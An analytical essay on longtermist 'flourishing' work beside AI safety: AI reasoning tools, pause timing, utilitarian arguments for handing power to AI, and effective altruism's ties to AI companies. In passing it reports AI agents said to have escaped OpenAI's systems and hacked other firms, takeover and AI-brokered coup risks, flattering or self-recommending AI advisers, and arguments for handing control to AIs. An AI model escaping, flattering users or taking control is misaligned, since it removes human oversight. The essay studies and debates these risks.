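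Together, the two studies suggest that a model's persuasive ability can serve either purpose, depending on what its developer or user wants. Finnveden would like AI to be much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, and he cites an early test in which models had this advantage. The British results suggest that developers could lose it if they rewarded models only for changing people's minds, as a political campaign or an advertiser might.

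AI could also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Finnveden worries that people will ask their assistants to protect them from views they now find repugnant, some of which may be correct. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a piece of speculative fiction, describes people falling into self-reinforcing cycles in which AI systems help them preserve false beliefs indefinitely. An honest model would not prevent this if the user could choose a different one.

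### Who pays and builds

The Future of Life Foundation, which incubates new organisations, has been one of the main supporters of this work. From 14 July to 3 October 2025, it ran a twelve-week fellowship for researchers and builders, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. Fellows designed and built pilot projects with advice from experts. *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the foundation's announcement and call for applicants, said the area could be decisive in averting existential risk.

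Several projects from that group continued after the programme ended, several with the foundation's support, according to a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter. The foundation was considering more fellowships but had not decided. The continued work is a reasonable early sign, but it is little evidence that anyone outside the field uses the results.

The foundation had also supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the essay that argued for speeding up these tools, so its fellowship is not independent evidence that the argument persuaded funders.

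In June 2026, Austin Chen announced a second programme, an incubator for software start-ups run by Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and Mox, a San Francisco workspace. *Surplus* (Austin, 2026) listed AI for epistemics and coordination first among the three kinds of project sought. The incubator would give founders three months of advice and seed funding, starting in late July. Manifund and Mox's website, *Surplus, an Incubator for Public Good*, described a group of about ten founders. Another version of the website listed Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure as the organisers and Berkeley as the location, and offered each start-up $100,000 in return for a right to shares later. If that offer stood, the group would receive about $1 million, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

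Chen prefers companies to charities for much of this work. He argues that a company learns whether its product is useful by whether customers pay for it, while a research charity can continue for years without finding out. He also expects a wave of donations from AI wealth to create many charities that need software. But if the main customers are charities that share the founders' outlook and depend on the same donors, their payments will be weaker evidence of a tool's value than sales to a newspaper, a bank or a government department.

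Open Philanthropy paid FutureSearch, which uses AI for forecasting, to develop tests of AI forecasters. Fewer people have measured whether AI reasoning tools improve their users' thinking. According to Manifund, a speaker at a hackathon on AI for epistemics said that AI had made it easy to build a working demonstration, and that the main challenge was to distinguish tools that improve people's thinking from those that are merely fun to use.

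### How much a head start is worth

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the market will build most of the valuable tools soon after they become possible, and find it hard to imagine extra effort bringing one forward by decades. It might speed up the most profitable tools by only weeks or a few months, but tools that are harder to imagine or sell by many months or even years.

The market is likely to serve some of the four kinds of tool better than others. Investors will pay for accurate forecasts, and companies will pay for help with contracts. Fewer people will pay to learn that a politician they support is unreliable, and an AI company has little reason to publicise a test that its model fails. The case for charitable funding is therefore weakest for forecasting and strongest for public tests and source tracing.

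Getting a tool a few months earlier matters most if it changes the order of events. Suppose a tool would help prevent a particular disaster, but only if it arrives before the dangerous technology does. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the technology to two years after it, bringing the tool forward by six months gives a 12.5% chance that it arrives in time instead of too late. Bringing it forward by one month gives a 2% chance. If the range is ten years either way, six months gives a 2.5% chance.

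The value also depends on how much the tool would help. If its arrival in time would cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 9%, a 12.5% chance of this would reduce the expected risk by 0.125 percentage points. That is 125 times the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill expected from $1 billion of AI safety spending. But nobody has evidence that any of these tools would reduce the risk of takeover at all.

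Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that faster AI progress could make the field's current software obsolete. When AI does most research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly, and a prototype from 2026 may be worth nothing. In 2024, Finnveden similarly advised against projects that bigger models would make unnecessary or that large companies would do better.

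Preparations that take human time are more likely to have a lasting effect. Researchers could collect examples of wise decisions, or record their own discussions so that future models can learn how good research happens. Organisations could build a public record of accuracy. Extra AI labour would not shorten these tasks much, so starting a year earlier could still make the tools available a year sooner.

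Another worry is that this work could speed up dangerous AI. Finnveden prefers methods that help people use abilities a model already has. These methods add less danger than making the model more capable, because a misaligned model could use its existing abilities in a takeover whether or not people had learned to use them.

### Whether people would use the tools, and trust them

Tools that correct bad judgment have to reach people who may not know their judgment is bad. Forethought recognises that its tools would do the most good if many people used them, but that most people won't look for them. It suggests building the tools into social networks and browsers, or selling them to experts whose work reaches everyone else, as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never see the data. Legislative staff could use the tools on policy proposals, and investors could buy records of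 whether companies keep their promises.

The tools might also help people who never use them, by making dishonesty riskier. A lie is worthwhile to the liar if its benefit is greater than the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm exposure would do them. If exposure would harm a politician four times as much as a successful lie would benefit them, lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 25%. A fairly small improvement in checking could then change many people's behaviour. But if voters already know that a politician lies and do not mind, exposure does the politician no harm, and better checking will not help.

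For takeover risk, the most important users of AI advice are the few people who run AI companies and governments. Finnveden wants to show them early what AI advice can do, and suggests starting projects inside AI companies, where the best models will be. These people have strong incentives to believe that their projects are safe, so they might replace an AI adviser if its advice contradicts that belief.

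Trust in the model is a further obstacle. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased, the reply was that builders would partly find out as they went along and could change the models or instructions. That may be enough for a meeting assistant, but not for a system that judges political claims. A later commenter predicted that half of the people the field wants to mobilise would think even a perfectly fair model was biased to the left and the other half would think it was biased to the right, and proposed a separate model with fully public training data. Finnveden's suggestion does not require everyone to trust the same model. Institutions with different politics could each train or check their own truth-seeking models, and if the models gave similar answers, people on each side would have a source they trusted.

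People can check a model's forecasts against what happens, but some questions, such as which digital minds are conscious, have no agreed answers to check against. If developers train a model on the answers that people find helpful, it may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Forethought considers this one of the two biggest risks of rapid progress in the field. In the worst case, humanity could hand the universe to digital minds that feel nothing, on the advice of a system that everyone had good reason to trust on other subjects.

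The other risk is that people will come to rely on an untrustworthy tool, and that the tool will keep recommending itself. This is a reason to be cautious about early adoption, but if careful builders wait, someone else's product will become the standard. Forethought therefore favours tools that outsiders can inspect. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on testing other people's tools, which is cheaper than building their own.

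The same tools could help people with bad aims. Companies could use a confidential mediator to fix prices, and whoever had the best forecasts could use them to gain money and power, then pay for still better forecasts. Tools that make commitments binding could back up threats as well as promises. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small groups gain and keep power to everyone else's detriment.

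Coups are the most worrying case, because plotters have traditionally struggled to trust one another. Each has to reveal the plan to people who might report it and rely on promises no court will enforce. An AI intermediary that found willing partners, kept their secrets and guaranteed their shares of power would remove much of that difficulty. The public could use similar tools to organise against a coup, but a dozen plotters can adopt a new system much faster than a legislature or an army. Developers can reduce this danger by starting with tools that work in the open, such as public claim checking and tests of AI models, and delaying tools that let small groups make secret, binding deals.

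## Does this work draw effort away from AI safety?

Someone who works on AI rights, space law or better forecasting could have spent that time on preventing an AI takeover. The strongest version of this objection, which few critics defend in full, is that this is a serious mistake because a takeover is likely, may be close, and would stop anyone from carrying out a plan for a better future. On this view, if people keep control, superintelligent AI can help them solve whatever problems remain. The same small group of researchers and donors could support either kind of work. Governments can also agree to avoid a disaster more easily than they can agree on what a good future looks like, and some attempts to improve the future would make disaster more likely. Some parts of this argument are much stronger than others.

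### How likely and how close a takeover is

Many people who work on AI safety think the danger is very high. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who leads alignment research at Resolution, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) put the chance of human extinction on the present course at 25% or more.

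Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to mark a year since the book of the same name, which argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They described how AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's systems over the summer, hacked other companies and chosen leaders among themselves. They urged readers to pass the book on because "we need all hands on deck".

These estimates justify a lot of safety work, but they don't show that little else matters. Most work on flourishing has value only if humanity survives, so a 50% risk halves its expected value. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the work will succeed at all. A 90% risk removes nine tenths of the value, and MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain.

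When MacAskill announced his essays, he cited much lower figures, including a 1% chance of extinction this century from a survey of superforecasters and Ord's 16% for existential catastrophe. Seth Herd replied that people become more pessimistic the longer they study alignment, and that their views should count for more. He admitted he had no study to cite for this. Another commenter pointed out that people who already fear AI are more likely to enter the field, and that those who reject the arguments have less reason to publish their views. This could explain why alignment researchers are pessimistic as a group, but not why individuals become more pessimistic over time, if Herd is right that they do.

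The case for urgency became stronger in late 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported that the group's timelines for AI progress had shortened only slightly. METR, which measures AI abilities, then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

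In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of this by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development.

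In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and wanted a pause.

Short timelines reduce the value of any project that takes years, including many in AI safety. Suppose a three-year project has a 60% chance of ending after people have made the decisive choices, and would be useless by then. Its expected value falls by 60%, whether it is about alignment or space law. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill applied this reasoning to university groups. He assumed that a typical member is 20 and takes three years to start contributing to AI safety. A student who starts today would be ready at the end of 2029, at least two years after the arrival date that Lifland and colleagues expect.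 MacAskill argued that many of the newer areas will still matter after alignment has succeeded or failed, so students would have longer to become useful in them.

Faster progress also makes some of the newer problems more urgent. If AI can replace a leading company's researchers in 2027, the company's executives may have the means to seize power soon afterwards, and someone will have to decide within months what character very capable systems should have.

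The forecasts could also be wrong. The same group's expectations moved by more than a year in 86 days, mainly because of one report, and another could move them back. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A research community that dropped every slow project would be badly prepared if AGI arrived in 2033.

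MacAskill disputes the common view that people should focus on the shortest timelines because their efforts matter most there. He expects very fast transitions to be chaotic and hard to steer, and thinks even the survivors would have worse prospects. Longer timelines also give a new field time to grow. These are good reasons to continue some slow work, but they are little help in deciding how much, because that depends on probabilities that experts revise every few months.

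### Whether the rest can wait for superintelligence

Many people who expect superintelligence think that alignment decides everything. Either it fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and people use AI to solve their other problems. On this view, a researcher who spends 2026 on the rights of digital minds is doing slowly what AI could soon do much faster.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives three reasons not to wait for superintelligent AI to solve these problems. First, some challenges arrive before that help does. An AI system may be able to run a police force long before it can give reliable advice on constitutional design, so a coup could happen before such advice is available. Second, some opportunities end early, such as the chance for rivals to agree to share power before one of them has won. Third, early choices affect who gets superintelligent help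 and how they use it. A ruler who has the only such system may ask it how to stay in power, and a company may have trained its system to flatter customers. In such cases AI could solve the problem, but nobody with access to it would ask the right question.

The replies cover some parts of the field much better than others.

| Problem | Why some work may have to come early | What could wait |
|---|---|---|
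| AI-enabled coups | A coup could exclude everyone else from superintelligent help | Very little |
| AI character | Developers choose it before people rely on the system's advice | Finer judgments about an ideal character |
| Digital minds | Companies may already own and use them | A full scheme of political rights |
| Space | The first large claims could become permanent | Most decisions about distant galaxies |
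| AI tools for reasoning | People need them for decisions during the transition | Tools that later AI could build in days |
| What the best future contains | Researchers need only enough to avoid closing off good options | Nearly all of it |

In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a reader suggested that if existential risk is especially high in the next few years, people should reduce it first and turn to flourishing afterwards. MacAskill agreed only "if non-urgency converts into non-neglectedness", and thought people generally overstate the case for postponing the work. A problem that can wait is a lower priority only if someone will take it up later. Later attention seems likely for questions that interest governments and companies, such as how to use new materials, but less likely for the welfare of beings that cannot protest.

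Some critics on the safety side accept that these problems are serious but doubt that research will solve them. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) made this argument about AI welfare, gradual disempowerment, moral error and several other topics. He compared them to philosophical problems on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and expected little more in the next ten. He also argued that a research programme usually addresses one problem, while getting any of them wrong could be catastrophic. He wanted people to look for ways to make all of the problems more likely to be solved, and thought a pause in AI development was the best way to do this.

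Dickens also explained why an aligned superintelligence might not solve them. Moral philosophers are close to a consensus that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. Even if an AI found the right answer in ethics, it would have to act on that answer when people wanted something else, and most alignment research aims to make AI do what people want. He expects AI to become good at AI research before philosophy, because developers have no reliable way to score philosophical work in training.

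One commenter, calebp, found this confusing. He argued that if humans can make progress on a problem, human-level AI can too, and that superintelligence would be better than us at philosophy almost by definition. So he was not very worried that people might align a superintelligence and then find it incapable of good philosophy. His argument is persuasive about AI's ability, but it leaves open whether the people in charge would want its advice or follow it. The case against waiting for AI's help is therefore stronger for decisions that someone will make before it arrives than for purely theoretical questions.

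### How scarce people and money are

MacAskill wants people to enter the newer areas because their supply of new researchers is "almost nonexistent", but he concedes that these areas have "much less absorptive capacity" than AI safety and governance. A field that can employ only a few dozen more people cannot do as much good as its neglectedness suggests, but it also cannot draw many people away from AI safety.

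Some people who work on the newer topics do not want a sudden influx of people. A commenter on MacAskill's memo who studies gradual disempowerment said they would not press a button to double the number of people working on all these topics if the newcomers were mostly consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results. The commenter worried that these newcomers would think too much about individuals and too little about how whole cultures change.

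There is little public evidence that flourishing work has displaced AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown much faster, in dollars, than flourishing work has. MacAskill reports the opposite displacement at universities, where AI safety groups are often replacing effective altruism groups. He thinks this has probably gone too far, though he admits that AI safety groups can recruit unusually well during the present boom. Nobody has published a count of people who left safety jobs for flourishing work, or who would have gone into safety if the newer field had not existed.

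The relative size of the two fields also limits how much AI safety could gain. MacAskill and Trammell guess that survival gets 10 to 100 times as much effort as flourishing. By that guess, AI safety would grow by at most about 10% if everyone working on flourishing moved to it. Dickens estimates that research to make AI more capable gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment research. If alignment research grew by 10%, the ratio would still be about 91 to one. Capabilities research has far more resources that could go to safety, although AI companies are less likely than longtermists to be persuaded to redirect them.

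An average can hide a more serious loss, because a few people may contribute far more than most. MacAskill himself argues that people with an effective altruist outlook tend to be much more valuable in AI safety than other researchers, because they look for important problems that almost nobody is working on. If he is right, AI safety loses more when one of them chooses space governance than when an ordinary researcher does. Forethought's founders and staff are such people, and at least some of them could do good work on AI takeover. The charge that this work draws effort away from AI safety is therefore more plausible for a small number of experienced strategists than for the field as a whole.

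Most people cannot move so easily. Tax Geek, a commenter on Dickens's post who studies how AI might concentrate wealth and power, supported a global pause but had "no idea" how to help bring one about. The commenter had some idea of how to reduce inequality. If someone like this stopped working on inequality, AI safety might gain nothing.

If people who own shares in AI companies give as much as funders expect, money will be less scarce than people to do the work. A new donor could then fund an organisation that works to prevent coups without reducing an alignment laboratory's funding, but the two might still compete to hire the same director.

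The charge is stronger against MacAskill's proposal than against what has happened so far. If 30% or more of effective altruists eventually worked outside the classic causes, as he suggested, AI safety could lose many people. A reader of the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked whether the movement should radically reduce its spending on biological and nuclear risk, or rethink how it divides resources within AI. Donors will need to answer such questions if the newer field grows enough to compete for large budgets.

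### Whether disaster is easier to agree on

The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to build something that would kill everyone, but they are much less likely to agree on how much power each should have afterwards, or on which values a superintelligence should follow. During the EA Forum's debate week, OscarD wrote in the *Discussion Thread* that preventing extinction would have a far broader coalition than making the future "large and amazing", although he tentatively wanted both. People who cannot win agreement on their vision of the future may also be tempted to impose it. Some AI safety researchers call a drastic step of this kind a "pivotal act", in which one group uses advanced AI to settle the outcome for everyone else.

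Tremlett, who organised the debate, was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond preventing extinction. He reasoned that a vision he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today, while most moral views recommend preventing extinction. He also knew of no uncontroversial value to give a superintelligence that ordinary attempts to control it would not already include.

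MacAskill shares part of this worry. When he announced his essays, he wrote that some utopian movements of the 20th century were extraordinarily harmful, and that people should be especially wary of any proposal based on a narrow idea of the best future. His preferred goal, viatopia, is meant to keep many options open. Much of the practical work also aims to prevent bad outcomes, such as a coup or someone taking all the resources in space. Rival powers may want such limits because each fears that the other will win. They could support a ban on secret loyalties in military AI even if they agreed on nothing else.

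But an established dictator has no reason to support rules that protect political competition. Agreements on AI rights or the division of space would also create winners and losers. On these issues, the objection is correct that building a coalition will be harder than it would be for preventing extinction.

Preventing disaster also involves contests over power and values. A treaty to pause AI has to settle who inspects whose data centres and whether the leading country may keep its lead. Choosing values is also unavoidable, because a company that trains a model has to give it some character. If people outside the company decline to discuss what that character should be, its managers will decide alone. The objection is therefore a better reason for modest goals and open negotiation than for avoiding the subject.

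### When the aims conflict

A single international AI project could end the race that pushes companies to neglect safety, but it would also give whoever ran it an easier path to absolute power. Someone who considered only the risk of AI takeover would support the project no matter how much it raised the risk of dictatorship. Safety work can also conflict with the interests of AI systems. The reader who asked about budgets wondered whether some approaches to alignment might be bad for digital minds.

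People who care about both goals also disagree about when to pause AI development. Holly Elmore, whom the podcaster Liron Shapira introduces as executive director of Pause AI US, wants a pause now. MacAskill favours slowing the intelligence explosion, in particular by pausing once AI reaches human level.

The main reason to delay a pause is that more capable AI could help people use it well. In the Better Futures thread, one participant guessed that a pause might be ten times as useful for improving the future if AI could already do much of the work. They preferred an international pause in two years to one now, though they stressed that their view was tentative. If only one pause is possible and the guess is right, waiting is better as long as the later pause is more than a tenth as likely to happen as a pause now. This calculation leaves out the chance that AI takes over during those two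 years, which is the main concern of people who want to pause now. Calebp argued that pausing once AI reaches human level would also reduce takeover risk, because people would have much better evidence about whether they could control such systems.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argued that the opportunity to pause might be gone by the time AI reaches human level. Human-level AI would be so profitable that companies would lobby hard against stopping. It would probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. One person with a good model might do work that used to take a team of PhDs, which would make secret projects harder to catch. He acknowledged, as an important counterargument, that people who lose their jobs to AI may demand a pause more strongly than anyone does now.

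The person who raised the question in the Better Futures thread asked why there could be only one pause. They argued that an early pause might build the institutions for a second, and would give researchers time to make later AI systems better at philosophy. Otherwise, AI may become more persuasive without becoming wiser, and people may mistake its plausible arguments for progress. The reply was that political support for pausing may be limited, so people might refuse a second pause if the first produced nothing useful.

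Others think any pause would be a mistake. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argued that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", because investors would leave and progress would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The argument depends on how valuable a future with superintelligence would be, so an optimist about flourishing can use it to oppose the policy that many safety advocates want most.

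#### How long a pause would have to be

In the discussion of MacAskill's memo, Wei Dai made the most worrying version of the charge, which implies that flourishing work could harm AI safety even without taking researchers or money from it. He thinks people may be unable to solve problems such as AI welfare, concentration of power and AI-driven persuasion without a pause lasting decades. A movement that tries to solve them sooner would give some people jobs and status that depend on having promising solutions, and those people might resist a pause or persuade others that it is unnecessary.

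MacAskill answered that people should ask how much good extra time would do, not whether it would solve everything. He thinks the value of a slowdown grows no faster than logarithmically with its length. If it grows logarithmically, extending the intelligence explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. He also listed useful work that needs no pause, including safeguards against coups.

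Dai replied that several problems may all need solutions before the future can go well. He gave an example in which the chance of solving one problem after x units of time, read here as years of pause, is

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

If there are four such problems, and progress on each is independent of the others, the chance of solving all of them is f(x)⁴.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
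|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

In Dai's example, the second decade of a pause adds half as much as the first when there is a single problem to solve, but slightly more than the first when there are four. With four problems, extending the pause from ten years to twenty is worth about 28 times as much as extending it from six months to a year, whereas the two extensions are worth the same under MacAskill's logarithm. Short pauses still have some value, since the first year raises the chance of solving all four problems from about 6% to 8%.

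The result depends on the problems being separate. If one breakthrough, such as trustworthy AI advice, would solve most of them, the curve would look more like the one for a single problem. Dai also expects thresholds, such as the point at which governments understand the danger well enough to choose a good policy. Such thresholds would make the last part of a long pause especially valuable. Neither he nor MacAskill has data on how quickly effort solves such problems.

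The new forecasts make the dispute over timing less important. Dickens noted that by the time governments are ready to pause "as soon as possible", AI may already have reached human level. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, campaigners who want to pause now and those who want to wait both need a working agreement within months, with the same inspectors and much of the same law. The participant who preferred to wait supported efforts to bring a pause closer, and accepted Elmore's point that arguing over the exact date might make any pause less likely.

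### Where the two kinds of work overlap

The whistleblower protection Hutchinson mentioned is one of several measures that serve both causes. Tests for hidden goals in an AI system can also help find loyalties that someone has planted there. If companies had to disclose what their most advanced systems can do, outsiders would be more likely to notice either danger. During the debate week, Peter Wildeford pointed out that much ordinary policy work on global catastrophes already covers many threats besides extinction. A researcher doing such work doesn't have to choose between the two causes.

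Lifland and colleagues warn that China will probably be able to steal the method for training an AI that can replace human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. Better security would help keep a dangerous system out of more hands, but it would also strengthen the company or government that already had it. Security serves both goals best if outsiders can still inspect what the owner is doing.

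Slowing down has support from both sides and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei set out five elements for AI legislation in an essay on pacing the most advanced AI, and described steps his company had already taken alone. A slowdown gives alignment researchers more time and legislatures a chance to prepare for coups. It is less certain to help digital minds or wild animals. Dickens doubts that people would use the time for problems most of them do not care about, and thinks an aligned superintelligence might do better than humans would.

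The objection that this work draws effort away from AI safety is weakest for work to prevent AI-enabled coups, because a coup could happen as soon as an AI takeover and many of the same safeguards would help prevent both. The objection is stronger for work on AI tools for reasoning, especially tools that companies would build anyway or that later AI could quickly replace. It is strongest for detailed research on distant galaxies and the ideal use of their resources, because such research will probably take years to affect any decision and later AI could do most of it. This research takes the most away from safety when the researcher could otherwise have helped to prevent a takeover.

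## Objections about human control, legitimacy and suffering

Critics who say that flourishing work competes with AI safety usually want a flourishing future too, and mainly disagree about what to do first. Others reject the aims of flourishing work. Some of them fear that a near-best future, as longtermists measure it, might have little room for humans.

### Happy AIs and human extinction

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, set out this fear in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). He began with total utilitarianism, which counts wellbeing equally whatever species has it. On this view, if AI systems can be sentient, their happiness matters as much as ours. They might also get far more happiness than we do from each watt of power, and could vastly outnumber us. The most efficient way to maximise wellbeing would then be to devote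 all resources to making AIs happy, even if humans went without.

Hendrycks allows that perhaps nobody he names would endorse human extinction, but he worries about a forced choice. In his example, the public votes to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian who expected AIs to make better decisions might see the vote as a harmful lock-in and release systems able to take control, accepting some risk that humans would die out.

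Strict total utilitarianism can imply that a much higher risk of human extinction is worth accepting for a slightly higher chance of a universe full of happy AIs. Suppose one plan guarantees human survival and gives an 80% chance of such a universe, while a second plan gives an 81% chance of it but only a 50% chance that humans survive. If humans would contribute a negligible part of the total wellbeing, the second plan is better under this theory.

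Hendrycks's evidence that flourishing-focused authors think this way is mixed. His case is supported by a quotation from Matthew Adelstein, who has worked at Forethought and argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Hendrycks also quotes Tom Davidson's remark that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. Davidson also co-wrote Forethought's report on how to stop anyone from becoming such a ruler.

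Forethought's main essays contain better evidence for Hendrycks's objection. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is better than many wonderful futures would be even if they were certain. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, humanity "survives" if an AI takes over and builds a moderately good civilisation. Neither the scale nor the model gives human control any weight of its own, so how much control matters depends on each reader's theory of value.

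However, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a person could prefer the gamble and still think it wrong to impose it on everyone else. In Hendrycks's scenario, a few people override a public vote, so they must reject that qualification. MacAskill also wants to pause AI at human level and opposes committing to any one vision of the future. These points defend MacAskill and Moorhouse well, but they are a weaker answer to the worry that engineers might accept their ranking of futures and ignore the qualification.

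Hendrycks also criticises a compromise from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, in which AIs with a great capacity for happiness get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium, though it would be two million galaxies if our descendants could reach 20 billion. The more serious problem is security, since beings with 99.99% of the resources could probably take the rest unless something made them keep the bargain.

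It is unclear how many people in AI companies hold such views. Hendrycks cites guesses by one researcher, Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they think AI would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that connect leading effective altruists to Anthropic, but these social ties don't show what moral theory anyone holds.

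His clearest examples of people who accept extinction are accelerationists, who value intelligence and complexity more than wellbeing. One is the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said extinction would be "OK" if humans were really holding the universe back. David Krueger, an AI researcher, similarly told Canadian parliamentarians that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

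A utilitarian has reasons to keep humans in control, at least for now. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, and a misaligned system would pursue its own goals instead of creating as much happiness as possible. So even someone who would welcome happy AI successors to humanity has no reason to rush to build superintelligence before solving alignment.

Hendrycks proposes that once AI can do most AI research, the US government might block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" inside companies. But a government that could exclude people from AI development for their moral philosophy would gain some of the unchecked power that work on AI-enabled coups is meant to prevent. He also recommends Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. Eigenism would protect humans from replacement by AIs, but would presumably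 also give little weight to distant strangers and people born thousands of years from now.

*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the EA Forum, called his essay criticising effective altruists well informed, recommended it, and urged them to have an answer ready.

### Human values or worthy successors

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described two opposing views underlying the disagreement. On what he called a "humanity forever" view, great futures carry on our values and remain recognisably human. On this view, a future in which AI successors made the decisions might seem empty, even if they reflected deeply on morality and did nothing that humans would find offensive. On the other view, a great future must be radically different from the present in its values and perhaps in the kinds of beings who live there. Moorhouse gave Dan Faggella's idea of a "Worthy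 Successor" as one version of this second view.

People on both sides want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AGI, so they can work together for now. Moorhouse, who did not take a side, thought they might disagree deeply about what should come next but might also find a compromise.

Forethought has no single position either. Adelstein favours a handover to AIs of the right kind. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, but wants many moral views to keep their influence. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, he also predicted, without recommending this outcome, that in most scenarios where humans lose power, "the humans in general feel pretty fine with it". Someone who holds the "humanity forever" view would find this prediction alarming, because contented people are unlikely to resist.

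Another commenter, Lucas Tucker, asked whether AI safety was therefore more about empowering the right people than about aligning a particular technology. Critics such as Hendrycks see that as a reason for suspicion, because someone has to decide who the right people are and whether they must be people.

MacAskill's preference for laws that expire after perhaps 20 years suggests a partial compromise, in which the public could ban any handover of power to AI for 20 years and then vote again. But if a handover cannot be reversed, temporary bans favour the successors, because a single vote against renewal is enough to allow one. If each vote has a 90% chance of renewing the ban, the ban has about a 35% chance of surviving ten votes. A permanent ban would avoid this problem, but it would bind later generations who might have good reasons to change it.

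The disagreement became public in November 2026. On the 25th, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

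Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

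Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but much less so for a central bank, a police force or a military command. Each of these could hand tasks to AI one at a time, without anyone ever deciding that AI should govern. The statements by Wang and Altman are weak evidence of a difference in principle, because both lead competitors of a company that had listed its shares six days earlier.

### Ties to AI companies

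Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to stop them and too willing to let AI inherit the future, so humanists should lead instead. These two complaints are separate, because someone with no shares in AI companies could favour a handover to AI, and a shareholder could want humans to stay in charge forever.

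The newer work has close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, whose list of neglected AI issues helped to start it, is now a strategist at the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character and constitution. He had led Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, one of the two groups on which Forethought modelled itself. MacAskill regards AI character as a priority, and the people best placed to improve it are those who train the models and depend on the company for their salaries.

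Anthropic's listing increased the sums involved. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that the company employs many new billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement.

Any bias from ties to AI companies would probably favor a later pause over an indefinite halt to AI development. An indefinite halt would probably hurt shareholders more than a pause that begins after companies have sold human-level AI for a while, though shareholders might dislike either policy. MacAskill and some others who work on flourishing prefer the later pause. Their reasons may still be sound, but the possible bias is a good reason for people without such ties to check the argument.

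Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered the related charge that AI companies warn of extinction to promote their products or get rivals banned. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. He also noted that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous can still wait too long to support stopping it.

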